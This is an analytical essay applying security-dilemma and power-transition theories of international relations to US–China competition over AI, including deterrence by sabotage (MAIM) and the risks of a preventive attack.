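In general, cooperation pays if

(2) *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

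where *L* is how much worse it is to cooperate with a cheat than to defect against one, and *G* is how much better it is to cooperate with a partner than to exploit one. In the first example *L* is 2 and *G* is 1. Better defences reduce *L*. Anything that makes cheating less profitable increases *G*, and this also lowers the threshold.

If the payoffs for exploiting and for mutual cooperation are swapped, so that exploiting brings 4 and mutual cooperation brings 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Jervis notes that cooperation can still be possible if the game is repeated. If each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, a cheat gains one point immediately but loses one in every later round. Each side therefore does better by cooperating if it expects more than one further round. As in the exchange over two regional hegemons,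 this reasoning fails if a single act of cheating wins a lasting lead.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States are usually much harder to destroy than people, which is one reason international life is not worse. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough on its island to wait and see what other countries did. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in the politics of smaller states.

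Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought their country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about racing China on AI is also about *L*.

A state may even gain by making its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened silos, since a government that can survive an attack has less reason to shoot first. An American company does something similar on a small scale when it reports a flaw in software that both the United States and China use, so that everyone can fix it.

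### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis then asked when one state's security really does come at another's expense. He found that it depends on two variables.

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given the technology of the day. It affects arms races through cost. If a country can cancel out a dollar of its rival's attacking forces with fifty cents of defence, each new round of spending will be smaller than the last and the race will die down. The balance also affects crises, because a government that expects the first blow to decide the war will feel pressure to strike before its rival does.

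Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Bismarck's quick victories, with few losses, had persuaded most European governments that attack had the advantage, so in 1914 they rushed to mobilise before their enemies could. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

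The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defences without alarming its neighbours, and it gets some warning when one of them starts buying offensive arms. Rivals can also agree to limit the arms and bases most useful for attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its own waters but would have struggled to attack across the ocean. The arrangement lasted until the 1930s, when Japan's aims expanded well beyond security.

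Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma remains, but rivals can often both be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of attack | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no need of offensive arms |

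Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right of the table. European leaders before 1914 behaved as if they were in the top left, but he believed the technology would have put them in the bottom right if they had understood it.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of these labels. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but one that can still retaliate after being hit is about as secure as one with excellent defences. A submarine-launched missile aimed at cities is therefore defensive in Jervis's sense, because it deters an attack and cannot easily destroy the other side's submarines. Missile defences around a country's own cities are offensive, because a government that no longer feared retaliation could threaten its rival freely.

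### Glaser: cooperation as self-help

Charles Glaser turned these ideas into a broader theory in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95). He argued that other structural realists had misunderstood self-help. A state with no protector should choose whatever makes it safest, and sometimes that is an arms control agreement. A rival might cheat on an agreement, but in an arms race the state might lose, or might frighten its rival so much that war becomes more likely. A state that wants only security therefore has a selfish reason to care whether its rival feels secure.

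In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), Glaser argued that even states with no altruistic motives should also build international institutions when these are the best tool available, because institutions can spread information about cheating and make deals easier to reach.

Glaser gives more weight than Jervis to what a state knows about its rival's motives. A 2012 article from George Washington University gives the example of Americans, who worry more about an Iranian nuclear weapon that doesn't exist yet than about Britain's large, well-established arsenal because they are confident that Britain wants only security. It also attributes much of the Cold War argument between hawks and doves to different views of Soviet motives, since hawks thought the Soviet Union wanted to expand and doves thought it was mostly afraid.

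The right policy depends on whether the rival is greedy or insecure. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser wrote that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but that a country facing an insecure state has to think about the security dilemma. Mistaking either kind of state for the other is dangerous. Jervis believed that British governments in the 1930s, trying to avoid another 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and helped to destroy Europe. Restraint is also not always the right policy under defensive realism. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser distinguishes military build-ups that are a state's best route to security, which his theory supports, from those that are not.

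His book on China, *Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025), applies this reasoning. According to a summary by the New Books Network, a podcast publisher, Glaser thinks the most likely cause of war is a territorial dispute, especially the one over Taiwan. He would end the American commitment to Taiwan, be careful about how much to risk in the South China Sea, and drop nuclear and conventional weapons policies that provoke China for little benefit. He would also strengthen the alliances with Japan and South Korea. This combination makes sense if Beijing cares far more about Taiwan than about American troops in Japan, as it almost certainly does.

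Taiwan may not fit the theory. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) reject other scholars' claim that the United States, China and Taiwan are caught in a security dilemma. They have a point, because China openly wants to take control of the self-governing island, and reassurance will not change that. Glaser's proposal can still be defended if China's ambitions largely end with Taiwan. If they extend further, the United States would have given up a valuable position for very little. Adam Liff and John Ikenberry, in a 2014 article that the MIT notes summarise, found a security dilemma between the United States and China but thought that genuine conflicts of interest mattered at least as much.

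None of the book's seven chapters is about AI, which makes the Taiwan proposal harder to judge. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. If China took the island, it might not be able to keep them running without foreign machines and parts, but losing them would still hurt American AI companies badly. A bargain over Taiwan would now require Washington to give up more than it would have in 2015, when Glaser first suggested one.

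His theory is more useful on technology policy in general. In 2003 he wrote that offensive realists would try to slow China's economic growth, while defensive realists favoured restraint in missile defence and in combining American and Japanese high technology. On export controls, a defensive realist would ask whether the United States gains more safety from China's shortage of chips than it loses by convincing Beijing that Washington wants to keep China weak. Controls aimed at Chinese weapons programmes should be more likely to make the United States safer on balance than controls aimed at the whole economy. But the same chips serve both, so Beijing may not see much difference between the two kinds of control.

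### Signals that a hostile state would not send

A state that wants only security still has to convince its rival of that, but governments tend to think their good intentions are obvious. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be its target should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis observed that, by this reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

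Words do little to reassure a rival, because a hostile state can say the same things as a peaceful one. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who uses game theory to study trust, argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can reassure one another with costly signals. A good signal requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not make just to appear trustworthy.

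Suppose a government could scrap a class of weapons useful mainly for attack, and that its rival would then start to cooperate. In the games above, either kind of government gains 2 points when its rival cooperates. A peaceful one moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation (from 2 to 4 in the stag hunt), and a hostile one moves from mutual defection to exploiting its rival (also from 2 to 4, in the prisoner's dilemma). If the peaceful government loses 1 point by scrapping the weapons and the hostile one loses 3, because it was planning to use them, only the peaceful government gains overall. A rival that sees the weapons scrapped therefore has reason to think the government is peaceful.

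Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return. These steps made an invasion of Western Europe harder, and Western governments that had dismissed his speeches began to take him seriously.

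Good signals are harder to find in AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to this. Such promises are useful, but a state could easily make one without intending to keep it, since no outsider can see what software a command centre is running. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download may look generous, but it can also help the developer's business. A government that stopped developing AI for tracking its rival's submarines would be making a sacrifice, but the rival might never find out.

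### Does AI favour attack or defence?

AI has no single offence–defence balance. In cyber security, the same system can find flaws for either side. Attackers have some advantages because they need only one way in, and because hospitals and power companies often take years to install available fixes. But defenders can test their own code before releasing it, and they know their own networks better than an intruder does.

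Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that as both sides invest more, the extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. On land, a few more troops may help an invader get through gaps in a thinly held border, but very large armies on both sides leave no gaps.

Software can work in a similar way. If an attacker and a defender each independently find 10 per cent of the 100 flaws in a program, and the defender fixes the ones it finds, the attacker is left with about 9 it can use. If each finds 50 per cent, the attacker has 25. At 90 per cent it has 9 again, and at 99 per cent it has about one. AI that helps both sides find more flaws would therefore make software more dangerous for a while and then much safer.

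The example assumes that defenders repair every flaw at once and that new code doesn't bring new flaws. Neither is true, so the dangerous period could last a long time. It also assumes that both sides have equally good AI. A country whose models are several months ahead might spend the dangerous period attacking its rival.

Biology looks worse for defenders. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI could help states or private groups invent new biological weapons. A pathogen can spread by itself while a vaccine is still being tested and manufactured. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. AI could shorten some of these steps, though people would still have to manufacture and administer the doses. This danger probably matters less between the United States and China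 than for terrorism, because a contagious disease would be likely to spread back to the country that released it. It is more a shared problem for the two governments than an advantage for either.

Nuclear forces matter most for the balance between rivals. Pruet and colleagues imagined AI exposing submarines, and other analysts worry that it could also find mobile missile launchers or make an impenetrable missile shield. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He may well be right, since a country that fears for its submarines can make them quieter, send out decoys or build more. Rendall and colleagues add that false fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

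Jervis imagined a world in which both sides relied on submarines but had become very good at finding them. He put it in the bottom left of his table and thought it unlikely. That world is more plausible now than in 1978, when few people expected machines to do much of the research. But there is still no sign that either country can reliably find the other's submarines.

### Why civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

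Jervis thought forts were the clearest case of a defensive weapon because they cannot move into enemy territory. AI, by contrast, is easy to move and repurpose. A company can copy a trained model in minutes and adapt it to a new task in days, and the chips that run a customer-service system can be used to plan a cyberattack later the same day. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not what its computers are working on.

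The commercial value of AI makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. Jervis noted that governments worry more about a neighbour's new railway if it has no business use, because then it must be for the army. Almost every advance in AI has a business use. When a Chinese company builds a huge data centre, American officials learn little about Beijing's intentions, because a peaceful China would want the data centre too. Chinese officials face the same problem when an American company builds one.

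With AI, a state also gets less warning of an attack. In Jervis's account, a country preparing to attack has to design, build and deploy its weapons, which usually takes long enough for others to respond. A government that already had a powerful general-purpose model could turn it to military use much faster. Since each side is partly guessing about the other's AI, both could conclude that they were ahead, a danger Rendall and colleagues also see.

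Some finished products are easier to classify as defensive or offensive than the AI chips and models behind them. Secure software, vaccine stocks and systems that detect outbreaks early protect a country without threatening another. A system that tracks mobile missile launchers is hard to explain except as preparation to destroy them, although a government could say it only wanted warning of an attack. Agreements about particular uses should therefore be easier to design than agreements about how capable AI may become, provided each side has some way to inspect the other.

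### Which of the four worlds is this?

AI probably belongs in the top half of Jervis's table, where states cannot easily tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the difficulty of telling them apart comes from AI's generality, and better AI is likely to be even more general.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage is much less clear. For now, the top right seems the better guess for the rivalry as a whole. Both countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so neither could use a lead in AI to conquer the other without suffering unacceptable losses. Cyber security alone may already be closer to the top left. The whole rivalry could move there if AI threatened nuclear forces or if one country got far enough ahead to disable the other's defences before it could respond.

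Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect. If officials in Washington and Beijing become convinced that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, they will behave like the generals of 1914 even if they are wrong.

### Mearsheimer's objections and Glaser's reply

Mearsheimer thinks much of this theory rests on distinctions that states cannot make in practice. He doubts that weapons can be classed as offensive or defensive, and the MIT notes quote his remark that "for every neck, there are two hands to choke it". In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), a response to one of Glaser's books, he also argued that the offence–defence balance is not a useful concept and that states cannot meaningfully signal their intentions. Even a successful signal would reveal little about what later leaders will want.

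Some interwar diplomats had already insisted that any weapon could serve for attack or defence, depending on who held it. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that even if the line is blurred, sensible people can see that some things lie well to one side of it. His answer works well for forts and heavy artillery but poorly for general-purpose AI. Mearsheimer's objection matters less for the other variable, the balance between offence and defence, because a country with strong defences can trust more even if every weapon looks the same.

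Glaser replies that information about motives comes in degrees, and that states should act on what they have. He pointed out in 2003 that Western Europe and Japan were not arming against the United States, although it was far stronger. Other realists said that resistance would have been hopeless. Glaser answered that a united Europe had the resources to resist and would have found the will if it had thought America was hostile. Europeans had judged American intentions and relaxed, which Mearsheimer's theory says great powers should not do. Trump's later threats to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, support Mearsheimer's point that such judgements can go out of date, but they do not show that Europeans would have been safer if they had spent the previous fifty years preparing for war with the United States.

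In his best argument in the 2011 article, Mearsheimer accepts Glaser's theory and uses it against him. Glaser says how rational states should behave, but he agrees that great powers have often behaved recklessly, as Germany and Japan did when they started wars that destroyed them. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would therefore live among reckless ones. It could not rely on deterrence, because reckless states sometimes start wars they are bound to lose, and it could not count on its allies to arrive in time. Mearsheimer concludes that such a state should try to be much stronger than everyone else and seriously consider preventive war against a rising power.

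This is a fair warning, but the conclusion is too strong. In the stag hunt above, the warning amounts to saying that *p* is low. If a rival has a 40 per cent chance of doing something foolish, holding back is a mistake when the threshold is 2/3, but it is still the right choice when better defences have lowered the threshold to 1/2. Mearsheimer also admits that going on the offensive makes reckless rivals feel more threatened and probably makes them more aggressive. Glaser accepts that governments make mistakes, and he wrote in 2003 that realists need a separate theory to explain them. Policymakers therefore have to judge how reckless a particular rival is, as they would under Mearsheimer's theory if they were seriously considering a preventive war.

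Because intentions may change, governments have reason to prefer AI restraint that they can quickly undo. The United States could restart a paused training run within days if relations with China worsened, but it could not take back chips it had already sold.

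## Rising and declining powers: the danger of a rapid shift

Being able to reverse its restraint protects a government only if it will still be strong enough to compete when it does so. Several theories of war start from this worry. They explain war less by how strong two rivals are at any moment than by how fast the gap between them is changing, because a government that expects to be much weaker in ten years may decide to fight now. The theories differ on which side is likely to start the war. This matters a good deal for AI, since it isn't obvious whether the United States or China would be the one in decline.

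### Which side starts the war

A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (1958), rejected the idea that a balance of power keeps the peace. He pictured world politics as a pyramid. The dominant country at the top has arranged trade, borders and alliances to suit itself, and while it is far stronger than the others, none of them gains by challenging it. War becomes likely when a country that dislikes these arrangements grows nearly as strong, and Organski expected the rising country to attack. He and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on great powers since 1870. The strongest contenders fought only when they were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and even then in only half the cases.

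Organski and Kugler counted two countries as equal once their outputs were within about 20 per cent of each other. Whether China has reached that point depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, its economy is still well short of America's, but after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, it has been the larger one for about a decade. Discontent is even harder to measure. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and supporters of the theory say this was because Americans were fairly happy with the British order. That may be true, but supporters could explain any peaceful transition this way unless they can tell in advance which countries are content.

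A rising country usually has good reason to wait, because it would fight at better odds in five years than it would today.

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), thought that either side might start a war, the challenger to change the rules of the system or the leader to crush the challenger while it still could. In his account, a leading state's commitments become more expensive to defend, its people consume more and invest less, and other countries copy the technology behind its lead. Eventually it can no longer enforce the rules that favour it. Gilpin thought this mismatch had usually been resolved by a hegemonic war, one fought over who will lead the whole system, such as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. A leader can also cut its commitments, as Britain did before 1914 when it left the Western Hemisphere to the United States.

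In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland blamed major wars mainly on declining states. He argued that the strongest military power usually starts them, because it expects a deep decline it cannot reverse. A state is especially dangerous if its army is strong but its population and economy are smaller than its rival's, since the rival will eventually turn those advantages into armed force. Germany in 1914 had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people, was industrialising quickly and expected to complete a large military programme by 1917. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight before Russia was ready.

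Organski's followers see the same Germany as a rising power that had caught up with Britain. Both descriptions are accurate, because a country can gain on one rival while it loses ground to another. Copeland seems to explain the timing better, since German commanders worried most about how much stronger Russia would become over the next three years. He also thought that when there are several great powers, only a state much stronger than each of the others will risk a war against all of them, but when there are two, either may attack.

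Hal Brands and Michael Beckley applied similar reasoning to China in *Danger Zone* (2022). They argued that China is close to its peak, with an ageing population and slowing growth, and that this could tempt its leaders to use force over Taiwan while they still have a good chance of success. On this view, China could be dangerous even if Mearsheimer is right in his recent forecast that it will not overtake the United States in the next fifty years.

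### The Thucydides trap

The best-known version of these ideas comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenian general Thucydides attributed the war to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison named this pattern the Thucydides trap. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. By his count, 12 ended in war.

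In Allison's account, the rising power wants more influence and respect, the ruling power becomes fearful, and under this strain a small incident or an ally's quarrel can pull both into a war that neither planned. He doesn't expect one side in particular to attack, and he doesn't think war is inevitable. Much of his book is about how four of the pairs avoided it.

The 75 per cent chance of war implied by 12 cases in 16 depends heavily on which cases are on the list. The political scientist Steve Chan criticises the selection in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), and some of the entries do look odd. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its economy was about a fifth the size of America's, so it was hardly about to displace the United States. Russia was falling behind Britain industrially when the two fought in the Crimea. The list also leaves out Japan's economy overtaking the Soviet Union's in the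 1980s, which led to no war. Replacing four doubtful wars with four peaceful transitions would reduce the count to eight in 16. The cases are also not independent of one another, since Germany alone appears in four of them.

Allison's two cases from after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany in Europe, both ended peacefully. Two cases prove very little, but they are the only ones in which nuclear weapons could have made a difference. Allison's list is good evidence that such periods are dangerous, but it is little help in estimating how likely a war between the United States and China is.

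Xi Jinping has spoken of the Thucydides Trap for years. According to Reporter.gr's *Η σημασία της υπέρβασης της «Παγίδας του Θουκυδίδη»* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by CNBC, he called in a 2014 interview for working together to avoid it, and in May 2026 he asked whether China and the United States could escape it. On arriving at the White House on 24 September 2026, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considers this the most consequential sentence of the visit. Corky (2026), in *Xi Jinping Lays Out the New Rules for Trump*, a post on the website Drudge Retort, quotes Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, who pointed out that in Xi's version China is rising and the United States is declining, and found it strange that Trump did not challenge this.

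After Xi's 2015 visit, Chinese state media said that he blames these conflicts on suspicion between great powers and does not think they are inevitable. If he is right, better communication should help a great deal. But two governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war if one is about to become much weaker.

### Why a growing state cannot make a believable promise

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how a rapid shift in power can lead to war. War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to settle their dispute on roughly the terms a war would produce, without fighting. One reason they may fail to do so is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

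Suppose two countries want a strait that is worth 1 to whoever controls it this decade and 1 the next. The stronger country is declining. If it fights today, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning the strait for both decades, and it loses 0.1 by fighting. The expected value of war is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5.

If the declining country keeps the peace, the most it can get this decade is the whole strait, worth 1. By the next decade, its chance of winning a war will have fallen to 20 per cent. Fighting then would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so its rival need not offer it more. The best peaceful deal over the two decades is worth 1.1, which is less than the declining country expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

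Both countries would be better off with a different deal, in which the rising one promises to leave its rival 60 per cent of the strait's value in the second decade. The declining country would then get 1.6 in total and the rising country 0.4, each more than it expects from war. The rising country's expected value from war is 0.3 if it also loses 0.1 by fighting. But once the second decade arrives, the rising country will be strong enough to break its promise, and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon stressed that the declining state can have reason to fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

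The speed of the decline matters. If the country's chance of winning falls only from 80 to 70 per cent, peace is worth 1 + 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.6, and the country does better to wait. The cost of war matters too. If war costs 1.0, as it might with nuclear weapons, fighting now is worth only 0.6. Peace is worth at least 1 even if the country loses the strait completely in the second decade, so it does better to wait even though its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent.

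In general the declining country attacks only if

(3) 2*p* − 1 > the larger of *q* and *c*

where *p* is its chance of winning now, *q* is its chance of winning later, and *c* is what a war costs it. With *p* at 80 per cent, the left side is 0.6. It attacks only if its later chances and the cost of war are both below that.

### What a sudden jump in AI would change

Organski and Gilpin were writing about changes that take decades. Populations and industries grow slowly, so governments have time to adjust their bargains. AI could make the change much faster. If AI systems took over most of the work of AI research, a country with a lead of a few months might pull far ahead within a year or two. It is uncertain whether such a lead would be decisive, but a government that was falling behind and expected it to be would see itself in the first version of the example, with its chances about to collapse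 and little time to negotiate.

AI could also reverse the roles of the two countries. In Allison's account, China is the rising power and the United States is the ruling power. But if an American laboratory were about to build superintelligence, China would face a sudden decline and have the stronger reason to act at once. An American promise not to abuse the new power would be hard to believe, because once the United States had superintelligence, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise.

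Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests a possible way around this: the American government could have its AI built to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Rendall and colleagues likewise mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. Such commitments would address the actual problem, which ordinary diplomatic assurances do not. But Beijing would have to be sure that the rule existed and that American engineers could not remove it, and Delaney doubts that Washington would want to constrain itself so tightly.

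Nuclear weapons should make a war over AI unlikely, as they do in the example. But in the example, the worst outcome for the declining country is to get nothing. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would disarm them and remove them from power, and that this would be as bad as losing 1. Peace would then be worth 1 − 1, or zero, while even the war that costs 1.0 would be worth 0.6. Nobody has an 80 per cent chance of winning a nuclear war in any normal sense, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But the example shows why it is dangerous for a nuclear-armed government to believe that it is about to lose everything.

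A government might also find a less destructive option than war. If a cyberattack could ruin a rival's training run without starting a larger fight, the loss from preventive action would again be perhaps 0.1, and nuclear weapons would do less to deter such an attack.

Policies meant to slow a rival can have the same effect as a breakthrough. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. The Japanese navy had about two years' supply, and its leaders decided to fight while they could still fuel their ships. The comparison with chip controls is loose, since chip controls are much less drastic and leave China's economy and armed forces running. But it suggests that controls that gradually widen a gap are safer than ones that seem likely to defeat a rival by a particular date.

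Some scholars think a faster transition would be safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge each other. Speeding up the transition would shorten that period, but it would also make the decline steeper for whichever state was behind. In Fearon's example, a steep decline causes war even when nobody misjudges anything. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if AGI does not change the balance of power much.

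### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that the temptation to strike first could be a source of stability. They expect no great power to let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to threaten to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. These threats give each side a reason not to rush to build superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

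The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under MAD a country strikes back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes before its rival's AI is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing where the limits lie and eventually letting each other inspect data centres. They see MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years while something more reliable takes MAIM's place.

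*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a stable stand-off would require each side to see enough of the other's programme and to be able to damage it. It cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran as precedents for sabotage. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China does. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test and decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

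The most common objection is that a government may not be able to tell how far its rival has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centres are fairly easy to count but better algorithms are not. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. A government could miss a breakthrough, or it could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack needlessly. The spying needed to tell the difference would also help each side steal the other's methods, which gives both a reason to hide more.

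Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without their proposal. This is partly true, since poor information would make both governments nervous in any case. But a government that has prepared its sabotage in advance and announced that it may use it can do more harm when it misreads the evidence. They argue more convincingly that the threat of sabotage might persuade secretive governments to allow inspections they would otherwise refuse.

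Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI development has no event as unmistakable as the nuclear strike in nuclear deterrence. Delaney adds that a government could increase its computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious occasion to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal falls short of the usual requirements for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

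Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at AI systems that design their own successors with no people involved. Most projections, they say, put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. But automated AI research is harder to see than a blackout. A company can automate its research step by step, with people still signing off on the results, and its own managers might disagree about when it crossed the line.

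Even a government that knew when to strike might not be able to do enough damage. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Training could also move to many smaller sites or underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. These points describe the present fairly, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening everything would take time and put a country behind in the race.

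Better defences could increase the danger at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. And if a country were known to be moving its data centres underground, its rival would have a reason to strike before the work was finished, which is another instance of the commitment problem. Supporters of MAIM therefore have to recommend policies that sound strange from a security point of view. The policies Delaney derives from MAIM include building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. But a laboratory that is easy to sabotage is presumably also easier for governments and others to steal from.

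The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Delaney lists possible Chinese actions ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments would escalate slowly and that early, limited attacks would serve as warnings. That might be true in a calm period, but governments cannot always tell a warning from the start of a larger attack, and computing centres that train AI may also serve the armed forces.

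Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole argument holds. The estimates are personal guesses, but multiplying them shows how someone can find every step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

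Mazarr thinks the danger is overstated. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one country control over the rest. He recommends that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, monitor them closely, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their own networks and data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. This advice is close to what defensive realists would give, and much of it is worth following whoever is right about the speed of AI progress. However, the promise not to attack depends on gradual change, because a government that could easily keep it while its rival was only slightly ahead would find it much harder to keep if the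 rival suddenly pulled away.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

RAND has published the most detailed work on this question. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which a country might use force over AGI. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

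The study, which later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers four factors, quoted in the newsletter Import AI: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep its lead. Import AI points out that this is awkward for people who advise governments, because a minister who becomes convinced that AGI will change everything may take its dangers more seriously but may also become more willing to attack a rival.

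In most discussions of MAIM, including Delaney's, China is the attacker, sabotaging an American project. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is a reason to worry at least as much about a United States that already has AGI and sees China about to catch up. It would have more to lose and better weapons to attack with, much like the declining leader in Copeland's theory. Somewhat reassuringly, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, even though it expected the Soviets to build their own bomb. But a monopoly on AGI might look more usable than that one did, because the early bombs were few and could not have stopped the Soviet army from marching into Western Europe.

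The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) similarly separates the period when one country is about to reach AGI from the period when it alone has it. It cautions that the two periods could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. This uncertainty might reduce the danger, since leaders who are unsure how close a threat is may hesitate to take a huge risk, or increase it, since they could imagine the worst. The abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* acknowledges both possibilities after examining past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons.

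RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a mathematical model and reaches a more pessimistic result. The model begins with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated rounds usually encourage cooperation because each side can retaliate later, but that threat loses its force if an early success brings a lasting lead. The conclusion also depends on the initial assumption that sabotage is worthwhile, which Mazarr would dispute.

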